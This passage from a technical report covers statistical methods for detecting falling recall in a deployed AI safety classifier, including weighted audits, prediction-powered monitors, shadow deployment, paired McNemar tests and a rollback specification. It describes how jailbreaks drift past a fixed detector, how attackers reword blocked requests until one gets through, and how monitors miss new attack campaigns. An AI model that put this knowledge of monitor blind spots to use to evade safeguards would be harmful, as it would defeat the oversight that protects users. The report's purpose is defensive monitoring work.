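The risk scores come from the models that enforce Pinterest's policies, but they are used only to choose what gets labelled. Poor scores therefore widen the interval without biasing the estimate.

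Over a year of daily runs, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% of a policy's average prevalence. The company also found that prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, another reason not to rely on reports to find misses.

For a safety classifier, the team would apply the method to passed messages and estimate the number of misses. The running example has about one miss per two million passed messages, so a random sample of 100,000 would contain 0.05 misses on average. An elevenfold improvement would raise that to about half a miss. Pinterest's approach suits categories where harm is much more common. Its simulation used a violation rate of 0.5%, 500 times the rate of harmful requests in the running example.

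For label errors, which can swamp rare positives, Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction:

corrected prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

where r is the labelling model's recall and f its false positive rate. With one harmful message in 100,000 and an f of 0.1%, the team would need about ten million human-checked harmless messages to subtract f with a standard error no larger than the true prevalence.

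Pinterest prefers to monitor the error rates instead of applying the correction. It compares the model with expert labels before launch and sends a random subsample to human reviewers every day. In many policy areas, labelling quality and changes in topic cause more of the day-to-day variation than sampling error does, and a larger sample would not fix either.

### Using human labels to correct a model judge

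*Prediction-powered inference* combines the two kinds of label more efficiently. A model judge labels a large sample, people label a small random part of it, and the difference between the two on that part corrects the judge's bias. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general estimator:

estimate = λ × (judge's average on the items without human labels) + average of (human label − λ × judge's label) on the items with them

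The number λ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. With λ = 0, the estimate is the average of the human labels. For any λ fixed in advance, the judge's expected average is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels and the estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is. But a poor judge makes the estimate less precise if λ is too high.

Suppose a harassment classifier correctly blocked 1,080 messages in a week, and all its misses are among 10,000 suspicious messages that it passed. People label a random 500 of these and find 8 misses (1.6%). The judge flags 20 of the same 500 (4%), including all 8 misses, and flags 3% of the other 9,500. With λ = 0.4, the estimated miss rate is

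0.4 × 3% + (1.6% − 0.4 × 4%) = 1.2%

The correction lowers the human figure because the 500 happened to include more flagged messages than usual. The table compares this result with the alternatives.

| Method | Estimated misses | Standard error | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 300 | Does not include the judge's bias | 78% |
| Human labels alone | 160 | 56 | 87% |
| Combined, λ = 0.4 | 120 | 44 | 90% |
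| Combined, λ = 1 | 60 | 71 | 95% |

The combination with λ = 0.4 is as precise as about 800 human labels without a judge. With λ = 1, it is less precise than the 500 human labels alone, because the judge's many false positives add more noise than its correct flags remove. The best λ is

λ* = Cov(human, judge) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(judge))

where n is the number of items with human labels and N the number without. When N is large, the best λ makes each human label worth 1/(1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the human's and the judge's labels. A correlation of 0.6 gives a factor of about 1.6, and 0.9 gives about 5. If the judge is useless, ρ is zero and so is the gain.

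All of this assumes that the human labels are correct and cover a random sample of the same messages. If people label only what the judge flags, the formula cannot correct for the misses the judge overlooks.

### Monitoring with a judge

Zhang and colleagues built a monitor from this estimator. It follows the procedure of Podkopaev and Ramdas but uses prediction-powered estimates of the loss, both at launch and in each later period. The monitor can adjust how much it relies on the judge as it runs. If it sets the reliance for each period using only earlier data, the false-alarm guarantee holds whatever the judge's quality.

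In the experiments, each time step brought one human-labelled item and 15 without human labels. An image classifier's running error passed the allowed limit at step 600. The new monitor raised its alarm at about step 760, and the version using labelled data alone did so at about step 800. A monitor that received no new labels never raised an alarm. In the language-model test described earlier, the new monitor raised its alarm about 30 steps sooner than the labelled-only version, and a better judge increased that gain.

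| Monitor in the language-model test | Average alarm step |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | about 530 |
| With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge, fixed reliance | 528 |
| With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge, adjusted reliance | 509 |
| With GPT-4.1 as judge, adjusted reliance | 450 |

The best judge cut the earlier delay from about 250 labels to 170, saving four weeks at 20 labels a week. A weak judge with fixed reliance saved almost nothing. One reason is that the corrected estimate can fall below 0 or rise above 1. This wider range requires a wider safety margin, and the judge has to reduce the noise enough to make up for it. These experiments allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, so a team that insists on 5% would wait longer.

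GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* simulates a monitor with the running example's labelling budget. Each week, a judge labels 100 conversations and people label 20 of them. The limit for hallucinations (false statements by the AI assistant) is a rate of 30%. When the true rate stayed at 28%, computing a new interval each week produced four false alarms in 50 weeks, while the prediction-powered monitor produced none. In a second run, the true rate began to rise after week 15 and passed 30% in week 18. The monitor didn't raise an alarm until week 38, when the true rate was about 55%, even though its false-alarm allowance was 30%.

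### From average loss to recall

These monitors track an average over all items, whereas recall is an average over positives only. The team knows whether version B blocked each message but not which messages are harmful, so it can't tell which ones to include when calculating recall.

It can get around this by giving each catch a loss of 0, each miss a loss of 1 and each harmless message a loss of 0.1, with the limit on average loss also set at 0.1. Harmless messages then don't affect whether the average is above or below the limit. A miss is 0.9 above the limit and a catch is 0.1 below it, so they balance at nine catches per miss, which is 90% recall. The average loss is therefore above 0.1 exactly when recall is below the 90% floor. For another floor, the harmless loss and the limit would both be 1 minus that floor.

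This solves the problem of definition, but harmful messages are still rare. If one message in 100,000 is harmful and recall falls to 80%, the average loss rises from 0.1 to 0.100001. No monitor could detect that from 20 randomly chosen messages a week. The team would have to oversample suspicious messages and reweight them, as in a stratified audit. But Zhang and colleagues' guarantee assumes a random sample and losses between 0 and 1, and a miss with a weight of 198 breaks both conditions. The safety margin would have to allow for the largest weights, which would delay alarms.

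### Estimating recall without labels

If the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, the team can estimate recall without any new labels. A classifier is *calibrated* if, for example, 30% of the messages it scores at 0.3 are harmful. The expected number of catches is then the sum of the scores of the blocked messages, and the expected number of misses is the sum of the scores of the passed ones. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, use this to estimate recall as

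sum of scores of blocked messages / sum of scores of all messages

They also derive the full probability distribution of recall, which gives an interval. It accounts for chance but assumes perfect calibration.

The method was tested on eight real datasets, in windows of 500 items. On data like the training data, the average error for recall was at most 1.2 percentage points. On shifted data, it was between 2.2 and 6.4 points for five of the eight datasets. Errors in single windows were larger. On a dataset where only 3.4% of items were positive, two standard deviations came to 18 points, partly because a window contained only about 17 positives and its actual recall varied a lot.

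A safety classifier needs much finer calibration than these datasets did. In the running example, the scores of the 400 blocked messages should add up to 19. The scores of the nearly two million passed messages should add up to 1, which is an average of about one in two million. If that average were twice as high, estimated recall would fall from 95% to 90%. Few teams could measure calibration that precisely, because it would take as many labels as estimating recall directly.

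The method is also least reliable when the team needs it most. Suppose attackers find a wording that the classifier scores at 0.001, and 20 such requests get through in a week. They add only 0.02 to the expected number of misses. Estimated recall stays at 95% because it relies on the same wrong scores that let the requests through, but true recall has fallen to 19 out of 40, or 47.5%. Kivimäki and colleagues acknowledge that no guarantee is possible when the relation between content and label changes, and they describe such changes as typical of adversarial settings like fraud detection.

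Calibrated scores are still useful for choosing which messages to audit, or as the judge in prediction-powered inference, where human labels can correct them. The table compares the methods by the assumptions and number of labels each requires.

| Method | What it measures | Main assumptions | Label cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded test cases | Recall on the team's own cases | Cases resemble live positives and take the same route | No searching or reviewing, but someone has to write and renew the cases |
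| Stratified audit | Misses among live passed messages | Every message can be drawn and reviewers label correctly; precise only if misses score high | Hundreds or thousands of human labels, and far more if some misses score low |
| Weighted sampling with model labels | Prevalence, or misses if applied to passed messages | The labelling model's false positives are rare compared with real harm | 10,000 to 100,000 model labels a day at Pinterest, plus human checks |
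| Prediction-powered inference | The same quantity as the human labels, with less noise | Human labels are correct and cover a random sample | Down by up to a factor of 1 − ρ² |
| Prediction-powered monitoring | Whether average loss since launch exceeds a limit | As above, with losses in a fixed range; recall needs special losses and weights | A steady supply of human labels, with a modest saving |
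| Calibrated confidence | Recall implied by the classifier's own scores | Scores stay calibrated as attacks change | No new labels, except to check calibration |

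## Would rolling back help, and what does a complete rule look like?

Even if the team has good evidence that version B's true recall is below 90%, rolling back helps only if version A would catch more of the requests people are sending now. The team can't tell that from version B's figures alone. To find out, it can run version A on the same traffic without letting it block anything, then compare the two versions' verdicts on the same positives. At 20 positives a week this takes several weeks, so the rule also needs a way to limit harm in the meantime.

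### A fault in the classifier or a change in the traffic

Rollbacks work best when an update has broken something. According to an Anthropic notice quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, new software for running Claude Opus 4.1 lowered the quality of some replies for 56.5 hours in August 2025, and Anthropic rolled it back. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's replies in August and early September. These bugs affected a chat model, but a classifier can fail in the same way.

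Recall can also fall when nobody has changed the classifier. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged, and its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Rolling back to a version trained on older attacks would hardly have helped.

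When Piet and colleagues retrained the detector every week on its own verdicts, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks instead of 4%, with false positives held at 0.1%. They assumed that attackers don't adapt to the detector, and they warn that this kind of retraining fails against completely new attacks. The detector would label such attacks harmless and then train on those wrong labels.

In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) also updated a toxicity classifier instead of going back to an earlier one. They retrained it on selected recent examples, weighted towards toxic comments it was likely to miss. Recall rose from 71% to 85% on a dataset of hate speech unlike its training data. They already had the true labels when they chose the examples, but a live team would have to collect those labels first.

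When Amazon reported a jailbreak technique, Anthropic's response was also a new classifier (Miami Herald, *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged*, 2026). An older classifier would presumably have missed the technique too.

A rollback can still help when traffic has changed. The classifier in the earlier example, version B, caught 98% of plainly worded requests and 70% of disguised ones. Suppose version A catches 94% and 86%.

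| Share of positives that are disguised | Version A's recall | Version B's recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.2% | 95.2% |
| 30% | 91.6% | 89.6% |

Version B was the better choice at launch and version A is better now, although neither has changed. To decide whether to roll back, the team therefore needs to know only which version does better on current traffic, not why recall fell. It will need to know the cause later, when it repairs version B.

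Researchers have developed methods for finding the cause of a drop in performance. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, estimate how much each part of the data that changed contributed to the drop. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates, among other things, the loss on inputs that were rare or absent in training, which a team may need to address by collecting and labeling new data. A team with 20 positives a week has too few labels to divide a drop among several causes, but it can check whether the missed requests have something in common.

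Some alarms can't show which version is failing. One of AWS's sample alarms averages the error rate over the old and new servers together. AWS warns that errors on the old servers can end the deployment, and suggests monitoring only the new servers if the old ones already produce errors.

### Running version A in shadow

In a *shadow deployment*, a second model runs alongside the one in service without affecting it. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes this as usually the first step in introducing a new model. The team here instead keeps the old version in shadow after the new one has taken over.

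Some evidence suggests that shadow running finds problems that isolated tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports that, in experiments on software upgrades for robots and similar agents, 40% of the faults detected before activation showed up only in shadow running. One type of fault, unstable retrying of failed actions, appeared only under live timing.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that ran in shadow mode before it could block anything. On its first day, one of its rules wrongly flagged a star-rating field shared by about ten content sources. The developers fixed the rule the same day, and the monitor then raised no alarms for 26 days. The shadow run spared users a daily false alarm. But 26 days without an alarm are compatible with a false alarm on up to 11% of days, and they don't show whether the monitor would catch a real problem.

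For the rollback decision, reviewers should check every message that either version flags, without knowing which version flagged it. This will also reveal some of version B's misses, because reviewers will see messages that version A flagged and version B passed. The team should start this review when version B launches. Starting later would add newly found misses partway through and lower version B's weekly recall figure, even though its performance had not changed.

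This design also removes part of the verification bias. Reviewers will still overlook requests that both versions miss, but this inflates both recall figures by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which version looks better. If version A caught 36 positives and version B caught 30, B's recall is about 83% of A's, however many requests both missed.

The main drawback is the extra computing, since two classifiers now score every message. Running version A only on positives that reviewers have already confirmed would need less computing, but it would find no new misses.

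### Only the disagreements count

Suppose the team has 40 positives that both versions scored. Version A missed four. Version B missed the same four and six more.

| | Version B caught it | Version B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Version A caught it | 30 | 6 |
| Version A missed it | 0 | 4 |

Version A's recall is 90% and version B's is 75%. If we treated the results as coming from two separate samples of 40, Fisher's exact test would give a two-sided p-value of 0.14 (the probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions were equally good). This is above the usual 0.05 threshold, so it would not be enough to conclude that the versions differ.

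But both versions scored the same requests, and on 34 of them they gave the same verdict. Those 34 don't help to decide between the versions, so McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the six disagreements. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one. The probability that all six favour version A would then be (1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or 1.6%. Doubling it to allow for an equally extreme result in the other direction gives p = 0.03.

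The same recall figures can give a very different result if the misses overlap less. If versions A and B had no misses in common, version A would have caught ten requests that B missed, and B four that A missed, and the p-value would be 0.18. A team that reports only "90% against 75%" leaves out the overlap, which readers need to tell these cases apart. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) cites a 1998 comparison by Dietterich that found McNemar's test preferable to a test of the difference between two proportions.

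The exact test is conservative with small samples. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated error rates in 9,595 scenarios. With 10 to 30 pairs and a nominal 5% level, the exact test gave a false positive in at most 2.8% of cases. They recommend the *mid-p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and whose error rate did not exceed 5% in any scenario. With five disagreements that all favour version A, the exact two-sided p-value is 0.06 and the mid-p value is 0.03.

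A team could also divide live traffic at random between the versions, but it would need many more positives than if both versions scored the same traffic. To have an 80% chance of telling 95% recall from 85%, with a 5% chance of wrongly preferring version A, it would need about 108 positives for each version, or 11 weeks of data. If both versions score the same 80 positives and version B misses everything that version A misses, the team has a 91% chance of detecting that difference in four weeks. This advantage shrinks as the misses overlap less.

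### Two ways the comparison can favour version A

An alarm on version B goes off after a run of misses, and part of any such run is bad luck. If the team compares the versions on the same positives that caused the alarm, version A has an unfair advantage because those weeks were selected for version B's misses. The paired test should therefore use positives from after the alarm.

Attackers' behaviour can also bias the comparison towards version A. Someone whose request version B blocks may reword it until it gets through. Version A might block the final wording, but the attacker wasn't trying to get past version A. After a rollback, the same person would reword requests until version A let them through. To reduce this bias, the team can compare the versions on the first request in each campaign. It should also count each campaign as one case, since 20 rewordings that get past one version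 are close to a single disagreement.

### Sandoval and Topcu's maintenance loop

Sandoval and Topcu, whose label-free alarm appeared earlier, published a complete maintenance loop for a safety classifier in August 2026. It repairs the classifier's verdicts instead of rolling back to an older version, and measures whether each repair is good enough. It reverses any verdict that their probe rates as more likely wrong than right. Across three classifiers and two datasets, these reversals caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe content that the classifiers had passed.

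The loop ran on one deployment, with Llama Guard 3 as the classifier. Each simulated episode added one new category of harm to the traffic, as in the earlier detection test, and then went as follows.

1. The label-free monitor raises an alarm.
2. The system obtains 300 labels for traffic with the same mix as at the time of the alarm, and retrains the probe on them.
3. A separate block of 300 labels serves as the acceptance gate. The new probe passes if recall is no more than five points below its level before the drift, and the share of safe items blocked is no more than five points above.
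4. If the probe fails, the system adds another 300 training labels and tries again, up to four attempts in total. After that, the episode goes to fine-tuning of the classifier itself.

The alarm detected every added category, but it also went off in 14 of 90 clean runs (15.6%, with an exact 95% interval of 8.8% to 24.7%). The upper end is below the 30% that Sandoval and Topcu had allowed. They acknowledge that the 90 runs are variations on one stream of traffic, so the real uncertainty is larger than the interval.

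Each clean run had 19,000 items. The running example's two million messages a week equal about 105 runs, so the same settings would produce around 16 false alarms a week. A team would have to recalibrate the monitor for a much longer stretch of traffic and accept slower detection. A simpler monitor that tracked the distribution of the classifier's scores also detected every added category, slightly later, and gave no false alarms in the 90 clean runs.

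### A gate with the same weakness as the weekly figure

Of 100 episodes, 79 ended with a probe that passed the gate, 64 of them at the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600. Sandoval and Topcu call these 79 episodes repaired, but recall rose in only 44 of them. It stayed the same in 27 and fell in eight, and the median change was a gain of 1.4 points. In the 35 episodes without a gain, the old probe's recall on the same gate labels was at least as high as the new probe's, so the old probe would have met the recall condition without any repair.

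The gate can't measure recall precisely enough to enforce its five-point tolerance, because its readings had a standard error of three to seven points. In one gate block that the paper reports in detail, only 47 of the 300 items were unsafe, so missing one lowered recall by 2.1 points. A probe failed that block because it caught 35 of the 47, one fewer than it needed to pass.

The same combination of classifier and probe passed on a larger set with 573 unsafe items, where its recall was 78.4% against a required 76.05%. Sandoval and Topcu had fine-tuned the classifier after the earlier failure, but they say their experiment does not show that the fine-tuning was necessary. Under the binomial model, a system with 78.4% recall would fail a gate with 47 unsafe items about three times in ten. A system whose recall had fallen ten points from 81%, twice the permitted loss, would pass that gate about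 one time in four.

A second run of the same 100 episodes used as many labels as the data allowed and repaired 87. Three episodes that had passed within the original label budget failed at every sample size in the second run. Five that had originally failed passed within that budget, because the second run drew different items.

The labels are another source of error. GPT-5-Nano assigned them, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of the items in this dataset. The 7% disagreement rate is also larger than the gate's tolerance.

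The loop's baselines can also drift. After each repair, the accepted probe's gate reading becomes the standard for the next probe. With a five-point tolerance each time, four repairs could in principle lower recall by 20 points without ever failing the gate. The monitor also counts the attacks it has just handled as normal traffic. Two of five tests with consecutive campaigns ended because the monitor failed to detect the next campaign. Without an alarm there were no new labels, so the researchers couldn't confirm that the campaign was harmless.

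Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge several limits to their evidence. They simulated drift by adding one category at a time on a fixed schedule, and have not tested the loop on drift in a live system. Both datasets consist of single exchanges in English. They tested detection on one classifier and the full loop on one deployment, and fine-tuned the classifier in only one episode. The probe also needs access to the classifier's internal activations. When given only the classifier's confidence score, it catches far fewer of the unsafe items that the classifier missed.

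Even so, this is a rare case where someone measured a whole cycle of alarm, repair and acceptance for a safety classifier, and two of its lessons carry over directly. An acceptance test needs enough *positives*, however many labels it has, and the standard must stay the same from one repair to the next.

### A specification for the running example

The following rule combines the methods from the earlier sections. It assumes about 20 confirmed positives a week, counted by the date of the request, with each campaign counted as one. The floor stays at 90% regardless of the latest readings. Version A runs in shadow from the day version B launches.

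1. Coverage, every day: for each route into the main model, compare the number of messages it answered with the number version B scored. Treat a gap above 0.1%, or a missing count, as an outage to fix at once. Send the same 200 seeded test cases by the route that users take, and roll back if version B catches ten fewer than at launch.
2. Collapse, at any time: roll back as soon as version B has missed seven of the week's positives, provided version A has caught more of that week's positives than version B.
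3. Moderate decline, every week: add the week's misses to a score S, subtract 15% of the week's positives, and set S to zero if it is negative. When S reaches 2, start the interim response and the paired test.
4. Interim response: block whatever either version flags. Then lower version B's score threshold until the overall false positive rate is 0.1%. Continue all counts at the original thresholds. The response ends when the version in service has cleared 180 new positives with at most 11 misses.
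5. Paired test: on the next 80 positives, count those that only one version caught. Roll back if the count in favour of version A is at least 5 to 0, 7 to 1, 9 to 2 or 10 to 3. Otherwise, keep the interim response and retrain the classifier on the misses.
6. Clearance deadline: version B may miss at most 11 of its first 180 positives, which takes about nine weeks. If it misses more, start the interim response and the paired test.
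7. Redeployment: a repaired version stays in shadow until it has scored 180 new positives with at most 11 misses. It must also catch at least as many seeded cases of each type as the version in service.

The coverage check should start from a list of all the routes by which people can reach the model, because comparing message counts can't find a gap on a route that nobody has listed. The Next Web quotes Anthropic as saying that its earlier risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

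After a rollback, the team should also check that version A is the one blocking messages. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway for companies' AI traffic that reports separately which revision of the rules an administrator has saved and which one is in force. If a new revision fails to load, the gateway keeps using the last one that worked.

The interim response cannot lower recall on the same requests, so the team can wait for 80 positives in the paired test. However, it raises the number of wrongly blocked messages from about 380 to 2,000 a week.

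The scores in the paired test correspond to an exact one-sided test at the 5% level. A result below them doesn't prove the versions are equally good, so the interim response continues.

The redeployment condition includes the seeded cases because a repair can fix the new problem and bring back an old one. *TRACE* (2026) warns that when a retrained model replaces its predecessor, the new model's performance on the original kind of data can change unpredictably. If the fault was a wrong model file or setting, the nine weeks in shadow are unnecessary. The team can reproduce the failure on the seeded cases, correct it, and redeploy once the old results return.

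### No change, a fall to 85% and a fall to 50%

The table compares the original weekly rule with the specification, assuming 20 independent positives every week and S at zero at the start.

| | No change (95%) | Fall to 85% | Fall to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule: average wait for a rollback | 13 weeks | 1.7 weeks | 1 week |
| New rule: average wait until S reaches 2 | 362 weeks | 4.9 weeks | 1 week |
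| New rule: chance of a collapse rollback in a given week | 1 in 30,000 | 2.2% | 94% |

If true recall stays at 95%, version B has a 19% chance of missing the clearance deadline and about a 13% chance of an alarm from S within a year. Either one triggers the interim response, so some healthy classifiers will block more harmless messages for two months or longer. But a rollback also requires the paired test to favour version A. If version A is no better, the chance of a false rollback within the year is at most about 2%, compared with 98% under the original rule.

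If true recall falls to 85% and the seeded cases show no change, S takes about five weeks to reach 2. Version B misses three confirmed positives a week instead of one, so about ten extra harmful requests get through before the interim response starts. The original rule would have let through three or four. Waiting longer avoids false rollbacks, but the extra misses may be unacceptable for a classifier that guards against severe harm. A team could start the interim response when S reaches 1, which cuts the average wait to 2.8 weeks but causes a false alarm about every 63 weeks.

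The outcome depends on whether version A's recall has also fallen. If it is still 95% and version B misses everything version A misses, blocking what either version flags immediately restores recall to at least 95%. The paired test then has a 91% chance of leading to a rollback four weeks later. If version A's recall has fallen to 85% and it misses the same requests as version B, the two versions will never disagree, so the test won't lead to a rollback. Blocking what version A flags as well won't raise recall, so the team depends on the lower threshold until it has retrained the classifier. Under the original rule, the team would have gone back to version A within two weeks on average, gained nothing, and soon seen version A fail the same check.

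The clearance deadline matters most for a classifier that was slightly too weak from the start. If true recall is 88%, S takes about ten weeks on average to reach 2, and has a 38% chance of still being below 2 after nine weeks. At that recall, Version B has less than a 1% chance of meeting the clearance requirement of 11 misses or fewer in 180 positives, so the deadline almost always triggers the interim response by week nine. After clearance, the team has only S to rely on, which would take about ten weeks on average to detect a fall from 95% to 88%.

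If true recall falls to 50%, the seventh miss comes on average with the fourteenth positive, about five days into the week. If version A is unaffected, it will almost certainly have caught more of those positives than the current version, and the team rolls back without waiting for the paired test. If the cause is a wrong model file or threshold, the seeded cases should reveal it within a day. If a new attack defeats both versions equally, the collapse rule usually won't fire, but five misses are enough to bring S to 2, so the interim response starts at the end of the first week in 99.4% of cases.
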